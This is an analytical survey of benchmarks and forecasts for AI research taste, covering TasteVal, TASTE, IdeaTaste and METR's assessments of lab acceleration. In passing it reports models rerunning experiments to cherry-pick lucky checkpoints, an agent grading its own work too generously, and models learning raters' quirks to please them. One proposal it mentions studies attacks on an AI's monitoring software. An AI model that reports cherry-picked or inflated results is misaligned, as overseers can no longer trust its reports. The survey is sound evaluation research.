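Keeping researchers away from the code might hide some of their taste, since people often get ideas from the details of a run. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by having Opus 4.8 do the Coder's job as well as the researcher's. Its multiplier was 0.80 working alone and 0.84 working through the Coder. The difference is well within the noise, but the data don't rule out a moderate effect in either direction. Opus 4.8 was also an easy case, because the Coder is the same model and presumably understands its instructions well.

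Much of the score seems to depend on how much a model thinks. Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 0.58 at the lowest reasoning setting, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum. Jaffe and Sherburn also tried a version that had to keep thinking between experiments until it produced 200,000 tokens or the running experiment finished. This version often wrote down numerical predictions before seeing a result, and listed in advance what would make it abandon an experiment. On six of the tasks, it got about 1.4 times as much from its GPU hours as the ordinary version at maximum, though the interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes no gain.

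Most people would count those good habits as part of experimental taste. But the thinking doesn't count towards the 40 hours, so a model can raise its measured taste by replacing experiments with thought. That makes sense for a laboratory short of chips, but it means the multiplier is a poor guide to intuition, because a researcher who reasons for a day before each experiment could get the same score as one who sees the right experiment at once.

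Jaffe and Sherburn tested one part of taste more directly by asking models to predict the results of experiments. For each of 1,173 experiments from four of the tasks, they gave the model a description of the experiment and the earlier experiments and scores from the same run. They divided the model's error by how much the scores in that run had typically changed up to that point, so an error of 0.5 means the prediction missed by half the typical change. Predicting that the next score will be the same as the last gives an average error of 0.61. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21, because training is partly random and identical runs end with different scores.

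The best models are now about halfway between those figures, so they can partly predict which experiments will work, but they are still far from the researcher who needs no experiments. Their average error has been falling by about 0.05 a year, and if that trend continues they will have closed 90% of the gap by October 2030. This is much less dramatic than a compute multiplier that doubles every three months. Perhaps slightly better predictions save a lot of compute, or most of the recent gains have come from something else, such as more careful planning or wider reading.

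Jaffe and Sherburn also found in the transcripts that people are still better at checking whether an improvement is real. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. If identical runs differ by 0.02, a gain of 0.01 in one run is not evidence of an improvement. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. It also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, while people usually changed one thing at a time and were quicker to cancel an experiment that was going badly.

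So a model can beat the experts on the compute multiplier while being worse at deciding what a result means, which Jaffe and Sherburn include in their definition of experimental taste. This weakness probably matters less in TasteVal than in most research, because Jaffe and Sherburn designed the scoring to have little noise.

### The fit with general capability

The multiplier might mostly reflect how capable a model is in general. Jaffe and Sherburn plotted it against the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. On a logarithmic scale, two straight lines account for 95% of the variation between models, one for models before GPT-5.2 and one for those from GPT-5.2 on. The multiplier doubles with every 15.7 points on the index along the earlier line and every 4.6 points along the later one.

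General capability predicts a model's multiplier almost perfectly, but this doesn't show that TasteVal measures only general capability. A model's release date predicts the multiplier just as well, accounting for 96% of the variation. The models range from GPT-4 to Opus 5.5, and almost everything about AI models improved over that time. Similarly, shoe size would predict vocabulary quite well among children aged five to fifteen, because both increase with age.

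A better test is to compare models with similar general capability. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the index in October, ahead of Fable 5.1, which scored 166. On TasteVal, Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.30 and GPT-6 Astra had 1.60, slightly below Fable 5.1's 1.72. The intervals overlap so much that these differences could easily be noise, but if they are real, TasteVal measures something the index does not.

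Google's Gemini 4 Argon also scored 166 on the index, but Jaffe and Sherburn tested no Google models. If TasteVal mostly measures general capability, Argon should score about 1.7 on it. A result of 0.6 or 4 would suggest that models with the same general capability can differ a lot in how well they choose experiments. An even more informative test would be to train a model only to choose experiments and see whether its multiplier rose while its index score stayed the same.

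The close fit is so far compatible with two explanations. Experimental taste may be a distinct ability that happens to improve along with everything else, as Jaffe and Sherburn suggest in calling it a possible by-product of general progress. Or there may be no distinct ability, which is roughly what Simon would have expected. TasteVal usefully separates choosing experiments from writing the code for them, but not from being good at reasoning.

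### Improving a number that someone else chose

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at MIT, has objected that TasteVal measures the ability to optimise a given metric. Much of real research is working out what to measure, but the language task, for example, gives the researcher a measure of success and a quick, reliable way to check it after each experiment. She never has to ask whether average prediction error is the right thing to reduce, or whether Zulu and Chinese should count equally.

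Jaffe and Sherburn accept much of this. They list the clean measure of progress as one reason TasteVal may make models look better than they are, and they ran a partial test of how much it matters. They wrote versions of four of the tasks that withhold the scoring method. The researcher is told that a hidden score exists and gets a general description of the goal, but never sees a score.

Withholding the metric roughly halved both models' multipliers on these versions, from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older Opus 4.5. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and Opus 5.0 might have lost anywhere from none to four fifths of its efficiency. The human baseline comes from experts who could see their scores. They would probably have done worse without them, so 0.54 likely understates how well Opus 5.0 compares with a person in the same position.

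The models' behavior is some evidence against the strongest version of Hadfield-Menell's objection. Both models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often guessed what the hidden data looked like and assembled a test from similar public datasets. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its own training data as a test, and the results often predicted the hidden score poorly. Choosing how to measure progress is a research decision, and Opus 5.0 seems to have chosen better. But someone had still chosen the goal for them, and a correct score for it existed.

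Another worry is that optimising a metric may require only familiar methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model sort 540 of the final submissions by originality, searching the literature as it went. Some submissions were *tuned*, meaning they adjusted a known recipe, and others were *composed* of known parts in a new combination. A few were *modified*, with a structural change to at least one known part. None were *invented*, which required at least one structural part that doesn't exist in the literature. None of about 1,600 individual experiments from the most successful runs had such a part either, including the experiments that failed.

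The experts invented nothing either. Of their submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. So the lack of invention doesn't distinguish the models from people, though it limits what anyone can learn from a model beating the experts. Either 40 GPU hours is too little to invent a method, or good use of existing methods scores so well that nobody needs to invent one. An expert who is much better at inventing methods than combining them would have had little chance to show it.

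In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report that researchers at Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU hours each, 75 times TasteVal's budget, to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. The researchers compared the results with a human technique published too recently for either model to have seen. Fable 5's method gave no improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's method apparently copied older techniques, and once the researchers allowed for how much it slowed training, it achieved at most 15% of the human technique's gain.

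Both models also reran nearly identical training runs and reported the luckiest results. Fable 5 described this in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The best experts on TasteVal did the opposite, measuring the noise so that they could ignore it. Bad taste in ideas only partly explains the poor results, because carrying out the idea was also hard. Owen and Bye found that newer models still couldn't match the human paper, even though they had probably seen it in training. On TasteVal, the Coder would have carried out the idea for the models.

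Sayash Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton found a similar contrast using Opus 4.8, whose finished work on TasteVal was about as good as the best experts'. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a report from Nature, describes how they took the research questions behind two papers submitted to a machine learning conference. One question was how to control a chatbot's personality precisely, and the other was how to detect faults in a kind of neural network. They gave an AI system built on Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 of computing for each, and asked it to do the research and write a paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers gave its work 2 out of 6 on one question and 1 out of 6 on the other.

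The system ran hundreds of experiments without getting stuck on technical problems. But it settled on a hypothesis too early, didn't go back when its methods failed, and reviewed its own work too generously. It also left much of its time and computing budget unused. This last failing doesn't show up in TasteVal, because the rules forbid researchers to stop before the budget runs out.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and the marks reflect poor writing as well as poor research. People judging an attempt at their own question may also prefer their own approach. Still, these look like failures of judgment, and they appeared in a model that does well when it has a score to improve. Huxiu reports that some experts blame the surrounding software for part of the trouble and think stricter controls would fix it. If so, some of the judgment would come from the controls rather than the model.

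David Pfau, another AI researcher, objects to TasteVal's definition of taste, which does have an odd consequence. If experimental taste is only getting results with less computing, then any procedure that saves computing has some, including a program that tries one setting after another without using any knowledge of what the settings do. Jaffe and Sherburn don't report running such a program on TasteVal, though it would be easy to do, and their naive baseline is a single weak submission made without any search. The nearest thing is probably o1, which typically just tried different settings for its first working solution. Its multiplier of 0.07 suggests that blind tuning doesn't get close to expert level, though a good search program might do better.

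One could defend the definition as useful even if the word "taste" doesn't fit. A laboratory with a fixed number of chips wants to know how much more it would get out of them by letting Opus 5.5 choose the experiments, and the compute multiplier is a reasonable first estimate. The name matters more when people draw wider conclusions from the multiplier. Hall and Myers write that, according to analyses of experimental taste, AI's ability to "self-direct research" has doubled every three months. TasteVal doesn't support that claim, because people chose all eight problems and the models only directed the work on them.

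TasteVal doesn't measure the ability to pick problems worth solving. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that if this ability is improving more slowly than experimental taste, the forecasts of AI progress they base on TasteVal are upper bounds. Letting researchers choose their own problems wouldn't allow TasteVal to measure it, because their computing times would no longer be comparable. A researcher might reasonably decide that a better mix of web pages for a very small language model isn't worth 40 GPU hours and that her chip should go to another project, but she would do best on TasteVal by ignoring that judgment.

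## How taste enters forecasts and assessments of AI-assisted research

Forecasters need a number for taste because they expect AI to automate coding before it automates the rest of AI research. Once a laboratory has more code than its chips can run, faster coding helps less and less, and further progress depends on getting more out of each experiment. For this reason, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a forecast by Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and their colleagues of when AI will reach various levels of ability, has a separate parameter for taste. The parameter covers setting research directions as well as choosing experiments and learning from them, so it includes problem selection, which TasteVal's multiplier does not.

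### A scale for taste

The forecast relies on a simple multiplication:

research effort = taste × experiment throughput

Throughput is the number of experiments a laboratory can run in a given time. The developers set the median researcher's taste at 1 and that of a researcher at the 99.9th percentile at 3.7. If a laboratory runs 100 experiments a month, its research effort is 100 when the median researcher chooses them and 370 when the researcher at the 99.9th percentile does. The median researcher would need 370 experiments a month to match that.

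On a bell curve, the 99.9th percentile is about 3.09 standard deviations above the median. If each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor, and taste at the 99.9th percentile is 3.7 times the median, that factor is the 3.09th root of 3.7, or about 1.53. AI taste then rises on this scale as effective compute grows. Effective compute is the computing used for training multiplied by the gains from better software, so a laboratory that learns to train an equally good model with half the computing has doubled its effective compute.

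The forecast extends the scale past the best human, with one milestone being an AI researcher that is twice as far above a laboratory's top researcher as that person is above the median. If the top researcher is at the 99.9th percentile, or 3.09 standard deviations above the median, the AI is about nine deviations above the median. Its taste would be 1.53 to the ninth power, so it would learn as much from one experiment as a typical researcher learns from about 45, or about 50 if 3.09 is not rounded to 3.

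Thomas Kwa has doubted this extrapolation. On a bell curve, fewer than one person in a billion billion would be nine standard deviations above the median, so nobody has ever observed such a researcher. Small errors in estimates for the human range also compound when extrapolated. If a researcher at the 99.9th percentile were worth 2.8 median researchers, one at nine deviations would be worth about 20, but raising the 2.8 to 5 would raise the 20 to about 109.

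The developers' reply to Kwa rests on a survey of 12 people and on limits built into the model. The respondents' informed guesses may be a reasonable basis for estimating the gap between ordinary and excellent researchers, but they are weak evidence about anything far beyond it. The limits do stop ability from growing forever, but the developers say these limits usually have little effect before superintelligence, and nine standard deviations is still in the range before superintelligence.

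A 45-fold advantage isn't possible on some problems. If a median researcher solves a problem in 20 experiments, someone who needs only one is 20 times as efficient, and nobody can do better without skipping experiments altogether. A larger advantage would have to come from choosing more valuable problems, the part of taste for which there is the least evidence.

### When better taste speeds up its own improvement

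Taste matters most to the forecast because improvements in taste could lead to further improvements. Better software raises effective compute, which improves AI taste, which helps the laboratory find the next software improvement, though the easy ideas run out along the way. The forecast's developers use the term "taste-only singularity" for a scenario in which, once AI does all the research, gains in taste alone make each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last, without extra chips or better coding.

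Suppose each tenfold gain in software efficiency raises AI taste by one standard deviation, so that every experiment yields about 1.5 times as much. If each tenfold gain takes 1.2 times as much research effort as the one before, it takes 0.8 times as long (1.2 ÷ 1.5), and progress speeds up. If each gain takes 1.8 times as much effort, it takes 1.2 times as long, and progress slows down unless the laboratory gets more chips.

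The answer therefore depends on how much better top researchers are than median ones, how quickly AI taste improves with effective compute, and how quickly ideas get harder to find. With the developers' median estimates, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, so there is no singularity. But the developers are very unsure of these estimates, and the doublings get faster in 38% of their simulations.

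They had no direct measurements of how quickly AI taste improves, so they estimated it from how quickly AI had passed through the range of human ability on other measures. Kokotajlo also concedes that they currently guess which METR time horizon, meaning the length of task a model can complete, corresponds to a given level of skill at choosing experiments. The forecast therefore partly infers taste from the difficulty of the tasks a model can finish, which is half of the speed-and-difficulty measure.

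### Putting TasteVal's trend into the forecast

Jaffe and Sherburn replaced the developers' rate of improvement with the recent rate from TasteVal, a doubling for every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This raises the probability of a taste-only singularity from 51% to 88% and brings the median date for superintelligence forward by about 19 months, from 2030.5 to 2028.9. The starting probability of 51% is higher than the 38% from December 2025, perhaps because the developers have updated their estimates since. Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations, not forecasts.

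The substitution's large effect isn't surprising. One doubling of taste is about 1.6 deviations on the model's scale. If taste doubles every 3.0 months, an AI system needs about 11 months to get from the top human researcher to nine deviations above the median. At the pace before December 2025, when the multiplier doubled every 14.0 months, it would need more than four years. The earlier date for superintelligence therefore depends heavily on a trend that was only about ten months old.

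The substitution also requires what Jaffe and Sherburn call rate transfer, meaning that for a given gain in general capability, taste must improve as fast in real AI research as it does on TasteVal, even though laboratories use many chips at once and TasteVal's researchers had one. The forecast's taste parameter includes problem selection, which TasteVal doesn't measure, so problem selection must improve at the same rate as the other parts of taste.

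Suppose a team takes two weeks to find a problem worth working on and ten weeks to run the experiments. If its experimental taste becomes eight times as good, the experiments take 1.25 weeks and the whole project takes 3.25 weeks instead of 12, so the team is about 3.7 times as fast. However good its experimental taste gets, the team can't become more than six times as fast until it also gets better at finding problems. A large laboratory can look for new problems while it works on old ones, so the time spent finding them may matter less there than in this example. But it could also run excellent experiments on problems that didn't need solving.

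This calculation uses only the rate of improvement. It would be harder to estimate where current models are on the scale. If TasteVal's experts have median taste, Claude Opus 5.5, with its multiplier of 2.3, is about two standard deviations above the median. If they are at the 99.9th percentile, it is about five above. Its actual position is probably somewhere in between, since the experts came from leading laboratories and universities but the baseline is only the best of a few attempts.

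### What a laboratory's speed reveals about taste

Assessments of actual laboratories avoid some of these guesses, but they measure taste even less directly. For its November 2026 assessment, METR examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and interviewed roughly 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

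The size of the speed-up is quite uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR is confident that growth in training compute doesn't explain the current acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to help from AI. Anthropic's redactions include METR's reasons for attributing so much of it to AI.

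Well-specified tasks are those that a program or a language model can grade. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's warning that the acceleration might not extend to messier tasks that are harder to define. Somebody has already chosen the problem in a well-specified task, so better scores aren't evidence that the models have got better at choosing problems.

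They also aren't evidence about whether people or AI chose the experiments at Anthropic. A laboratory could double its pace because AI picks better experiments, or because people pick the same experiments as before and AI runs them sooner. METR understands that AI can't yet make major contributions entirely on its own to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers told METR of signs that this could soon change. That suggests people were still making many of the important choices.

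Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to work for better software alone to double the overall pace of progress. Progress also comes from more training compute, so software would have to improve more than twice as fast as before. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty. Finding software improvements takes both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. She assumes that these matter equally, so without extra computing, labour would have to speed up by the square of that range, or four to nine times. She raises her guess to about ten because ideas get harder to find as progress accelerates. Anthropic staff informally report about 12.

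Her calculation assumes that AI improves only labour. But better taste would act like extra computing for experiments, because each experiment would yield more. Suppose software is improving 2.5 times as fast as before. If taste hasn't changed, labour has to be 6.25 times as fast, but if taste has doubled, labour only has to be about 3.1 times as fast. How much taste has improved therefore can't be inferred from the overall pace. The reports from staff fit the explanation with faster labour better, but an earlier METR study found that people systematically overestimated how much AI was speeding them up.

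Anthropic's safety policy doesn't make this distinction either. As Cotra describes it, the policy has a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A laboratory could meet the threshold while people made every decision about what to research, so meeting it isn't evidence that AI has acquired taste. The threshold is still sensible if the policy's purpose is to warn of rapid progress, which may be dangerous whoever chooses the problems.

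### What the laboratories report about judgment

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, meaning a system that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction. Some of these tasks would take a skilled researcher several days. By that definition, an intern doesn't need to be able to choose problems. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

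OpenAI's best evidence about judgment is probably how often people had to step in. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Some interventions presumably corrected a bad decision, while others may only have supplied a missing fact. The figures also leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Open-ended research is often hard to classify as a success or a failure, so the tasks that most depend on taste may be underrepresented.

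OpenAI also reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but this is not enough to show that taste improved. A researcher with better taste needs fewer experiments to get the same result, so a rising count could mean that her judgment has improved and she is attempting more, or that she no longer thinks before running experiments. OpenAI notes that its computing capacity had also grown a great deal. Nobody can tell which explanation is right without knowing what the experiments achieved.

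OpenAI expects that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. If problem selection is one of those tasks, people's taste will matter more as AI takes over the other work, at least for a while.

Anthropic proposed its own public measurements the same month. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of AI research and development AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing. AI's share of the work doesn't measure the quality of its decisions, since an agent could do 95% of the work on a badly chosen project. To assess judgment, the company has separately compared the next steps that people and models chose in real research sessions.

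Records of how laboratories allocate computing power might be more useful for studying taste. A laboratory that gives a fifth of its chips to one research direction has made a costly prediction that the direction is worth that much computing power, and others could check the prediction a few years later. They would need to know who made the decision and what the alternatives were, but a company may be reluctant to publish either.

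People already use the share of research work done by AI to forecast when AI will take over choosing research directions. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd, whose extrapolation of Anthropic's data has Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027. This assumes that AI will get better at choosing research directions about as fast as it has taken over the rest of the work. Putting TasteVal into the AI Futures Model requires much the same assumption.

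METR (2026) found some evidence that a model can solve hard software tasks and still make poor research choices. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June, METR tested it on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved before. On a more open-ended research task, the same model chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. One task is very little evidence, but well-specified tasks would not have revealed these mistakes.

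In November METR reported more tests of this kind. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. METR nevertheless rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it. The bar must therefore be lower than what METR would want to use, but the improvement may still be real. METR's researchers judged the designs without waiting to see whether the evaluations would prove informative, so the result is only as reliable as their sense of what makes a good evaluation.

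## Taste as agreement with experienced researchers

Several tests of research taste rely on researchers' judgment more systematically than METR did. They measure an AI system's taste by how closely its preferences match those of experienced researchers.

This approach separates judgment from execution better than TasteVal does. A system that only has to pick the better of two proposals can't raise its score by programming quickly or running more experiments. The approach also works for problem selection, and it takes hours instead of years because nobody has to carry out the research. But experienced researchers may be wrong, and they often disagree with each other.

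### Ninety-two pairs of safety proposals

In the most careful test of this kind, *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 AI safety research proposals, three for each of 45 questions. One question was how to anticipate attacks that existing safety tests don't include. One of the proposals for it was to find out whether observing side effects such as delays makes it easier for an AI system to attack the software that monitors it.

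Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, judged the proposals. For each question, four of them scored every proposal from 1 (a typical idea from a language model) to 5 (an idea worthy of a full-time researcher). They then formed two pairs, discussed their disagreements within each pair and revised their scores. Because the pairs worked separately, Baig and colleagues could check each researcher's preferences against those of the two people in the other pair.

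At first, the researchers' preferences matched those of the other pair 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After the discussions, the preferences that researchers held with strong confidence matched 68% of the time.

Neither step did much alone. Strong confidence before discussion gave 59%, and discussion regardless of confidence gave 49%. Averaging the two partners' original scores didn't help either, so people seem to have learned something from talking that averaging missed, perhaps which of their judgments deserved confidence. The 68% comes from only about 60 comparisons, though, so it could easily be ten points too high or too low.

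For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that one confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, and they counted that researcher's preference as the correct answer. To estimate how well an expert would do, they drew a score for each proposal at random from the other pair of researchers. The proposal with the higher drawn score was the correct answer 77% of the time.

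Claude Fable 5 scored highest of the 19 models, at 60%, and was the only one above the range that guessing would usually produce. Claude Opus 5 scored 51% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48%, although both were among the strongest models on general benchmarks. The much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 56%. Unlike TasteVal's scores, these don't follow general capability closely. Agreement with experts could be a separate ability, but each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so much of the ranking may be chance.

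The wording of the request also matters to these scores, which come from asking each model to predict what a particular researcher preferred. When Baig and colleagues asked the models for their own judgment instead, Opus 5's score rose from 51% to 62% and Fable 5's stayed at 60%.

Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but only 31% on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same one. On those 18 pairs, it gave too much weight to how directly each proposal answered the question, although the instructions said to ignore this. Hiding the question raised its score on them to 47%.

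This looks more like a failure to follow instructions than bad taste, and 69% is close to the researchers' own 76% on pairs from different questions. But hiding the questions lowered Fable 5's score on those pairs to 61%, so 69% is the most favourable of several available figures.

### Whose judgment the labels record

Some readers objected that the researchers put very little work into each label. They had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. Someone choosing a project for the next four months would want longer. Another reader pointed out that the researchers, unlike the models, could talk to each other, so the fair conclusion is that models do worse than researchers who have discussed the proposals in pairs.

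The developers largely accept that second point, but they expect a reasoning model to benefit more from thinking time than from a scripted debate. The evidence on thinking time is mixed. Fable 5's score rose from 48% at the lowest effort to 60% at the highest, but most other models gained little or nothing.

The small number of researchers is probably a worse problem than the small amount of time. Two of the ten supplied the correct answers for 65 of the 92 pairs of proposals, and four supplied none. A researcher who is rarely sure of her judgments therefore has almost no influence on what counts as good taste, though she may be a better judge than a colleague who is always sure. On 16 pairs of proposals, the researchers in the other pair mostly preferred the proposal that counts as wrong, so a model that agreed with them would lose marks.

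Many pairs also share proposals. Four proposals appear in ten pairs each, so an unusual opinion about one of them can affect ten answers. When Baig and colleagues removed these four, 52 pairs remained, the estimate for human experts fell from 77% to about 70%, and Fable 5 scored 62%. The gap between them shrank from 17 points to 8, which is too small to establish with 52 pairs.

A model could also do well by learning the scoring habits of the researchers whose answers it is judged against. When Baig and colleagues gave the models examples of the researchers' earlier scores and comments, Kimi K3 improved from 59% to 66%, higher than Fable 5 scored in any version, while Opus 5 got worse. The models' explanations often relied on crude observations about individuals, for example that one researcher "clusters at 3" and saves her rare 4s for certain kinds of project. Such observations would help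 an assistant please her, but they aren't knowledge about research.

### How far disagreement limits a score

Suppose that one proposal in every pair really is better, and that each researcher picks it with probability *a*, making mistakes independently of the others. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

If they agree 68% of the time, *a* is 0.8, since 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. A judge who was always right would then match a researcher's preferences only 80% of the time, because the researcher is wrong about the other 20%. The same judge would score 62% with the original 53% agreement and about 87% with 77% agreement.

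87% is a reasonable guess at the highest score that good judgment could earn on TASTE. This assumes that the researchers who set the answers were as reliable as those who checked them. The first group had to be strongly confident in their answers and the checkers did not, so the answers may be more reliable than the checks. If the answers were all correct, the checkers would be right 77% of the time and a perfect judge would score 100%. The two groups would agree equally often in both cases, so their agreement rate doesn't show which is true.

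Unreliable answers also make differences between judges look smaller. If researchers are right 87% of the time, Fable 5's score of 60% means it picked the better proposal about 64% of the time. The true gap between the researchers and Fable 5 would then be 23 points instead of the measured 17.

When researchers agree with each other no more often than chance, their preferences can't show which proposals are better. In an earlier round, Baig and colleagues had researchers compare AI-written proposals with human ones, and each kind won about half the time. This doesn't show that the two kinds were equally good, because the researchers also agreed with each other only about half the time, and judges who agree that little would split about evenly between any two kinds of proposal.

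Whether more effort would raise the limit depends on why people disagree. Baig and colleagues used Fable 5 to sort the reasons for 129 disagreements. In about a third, someone had misread the proposal, found the text confusing or didn't know about earlier work. More time would fix most of those. In another 23%, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new settings, and nobody could know at the time who would turn out to be right.

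A further 21% came from weighing importance, novelty and tractability differently. In one case, two researchers discussed a plan to check whether attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules leave traces. One liked it because it was a simple first step, but her partner thought it wasn't novel enough. They understood each other and kept their preferences. If research can be good in several ways, as Tao thinks mathematics can, neither has to be mistaken, and they might never agree however long they talk.

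Baig and colleagues reduce these problems by keeping only pairs with a wide gap in scores. This makes the answers more reliable but leaves out close decisions, which are most of what a laboratory faces when it chooses among proposals that have already passed a first screening.

### Comparing AI proposals with what a field did next

One can look at what a whole field decided to work on instead of asking a few experts what they prefer. For *IdeaTaste*, Zhong and colleagues collected the literature of four areas of AI research up to the end of 2025. AI agents built on six language models searched this literature and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. The researchers then compared the proposals with 11,566 papers released in the same fields between January and August 2026.

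They measured the overlap between two documents' citations by dividing the number of sources both cite by the number of different sources cited in either. If a proposal and a paper each cite 20 sources and have five in common, their overlap is 5 ÷ 35, or about 14%. To compare ideas, they had one language model summarise each document under headings such as problem, approach and research plan, and another judge which parts matched.

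Rare matches count for more. If a share *p* of the 2026 papers match another 2026 paper on some part, that part has a weight of −log₂ *p*. Among papers on machine learning systems, 28% share a problem with another paper but only 4% share an approach, so matching an approach counts about two and a half times as much as matching a problem.

On average, the agents reached 26% of the human level on citations and 18% on ideas. The human level is how closely the 2026 papers match one another, and it is low. On ideas it is between 11% and 14%, so 18% of it is about two percentage points. Researchers in the same field mostly do different things, so their choices are a loose standard for judging taste.

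A proposal can address the same problem as a paper but take a different approach. For example, some language models consist of many specialised parts and use only a few for each word. They run slowly on a small device that has to keep fetching parts from storage. In one 2026 paper, researchers retrained the model to reuse parts it had used recently. An AI system instead proposed predicting from the user's request which parts the model would need, and fetching them early. This doesn't match the paper's approach, but the comparison doesn't show that it is a worse idea.

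Zhong and colleagues accept that a proposal that matches no paper could still be good. To check, they gave eleven reviewers 192 documents, half proposals and half 2026 papers, without saying which were which. On a scale from 0 to 100, the papers averaged 49 overall and the proposals 39. For expected success, proposals that matched no paper scored 47, while those that matched one scored 54. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals are weaker directions rather than opportunities that the field overlooked.

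That conclusion seems too strong. The two kinds of proposal got almost the same overall rating, 38 and 39. Published abstracts usually report that a method worked, which no proposal can do, so the papers had an advantage on expected success. Reviewers also labelled 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, compared with 39% of the papers, so they could often guess which documents were proposals.

The comparison between models casts more doubt on the idea that matching shows taste. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest model, matched the most ideas but got the worst reviews, with an overall rating of 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer but got the best reviews of any model, with a rating of 46.9, and scored higher than the published papers on soundness. With 16 proposals per model, this could be partly luck. Vague proposals may also be easier to match.

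### Describing preferences without grading them

In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) gave eight models the goal and results of a machine learning project and two possible next steps. The project's authors had recommended one step, and the other came from a similar paper. Because the step from the similar paper might be better, Trehan and Chopra record only whether a model's choice matches the authors' recommendation, and don't score the model's taste as high or low.

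Each model compared 80 pairs of steps twice, with the order of the options reversed the second time. Models chose the authors' step both times in 45% to 67.5% of pairs, depending on the model, and the other step both times in 15% to 36%. In the remaining pairs, the choice changed with the order. A test that presented each pair only once would have counted some of these choices as agreement and others as disagreement, though the models had no stable preference.

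The consistent disagreements weren't random, because on 24 of the pairs at least four models preferred the step the authors hadn't recommended. The models may share a blind spot, or they may have noticed something the authors missed. A small pilot with ten people doesn't settle the question, since only 61% of their answers favoured the authors' step.

A model can reasonably disagree with researchers about what to work on next. In one example, an AI assistant for scientists sent each request to the right component 90% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 proposed making it more reliable on long tasks, because a ten-step task with 90% accuracy at each step succeeds only about 35% of the time. The authors had recommended better links to scientific computing systems. When asked to predict what the authors would choose, Opus 4.5 gave their answer instead. A test that rewards agreement would score the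 second answer higher, even though the first expressed the model's own judgment.

Describing a model's taste without scoring it avoids calling such answers mistakes. But a description is less useful for deciding whether to let a model choose projects, because two models can have different tastes without either being the better judge.

### Training a model on experts' preferences

If experts' preferences follow a pattern, a model can learn it. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, asked scientists to rate AI-generated hypotheses on puzzles from their own recent papers, and obtained 25,139 usable sets of ratings. They used these to train a reward model, which gives each hypothesis a score *s* such that:

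probability that an expert prefers the first = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂))

The predicted probability that an expert chooses the first of two hypotheses is 50% if their scores are equal and 73% if the first scores one point higher. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the experts' choices.

Given two hypotheses held back from training, the biology version predicted which one an expert would rate as more novel 69% of the time, more feasible 62%, and more probable 67%. Existing reward models did little better than chance. Bao and colleagues also found that independent reviewers at 46 conferences agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the time, so their model agreed with experts more often than reviewers agreed with each other.

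This doesn't show that the model has better taste than a reviewer. The reviewers judged finished papers, mostly other people's, while the scientists judged ideas about their own work. Even on the same task, a model trained on thousands of people could predict one person better than another person can, because individual quirks average out in training. By the formula for agreement, two reviewers who agree 61% of the time would each match a perfect judge about 73% of the time, so a model could score well above 61% just by learning what reviewers have in common.

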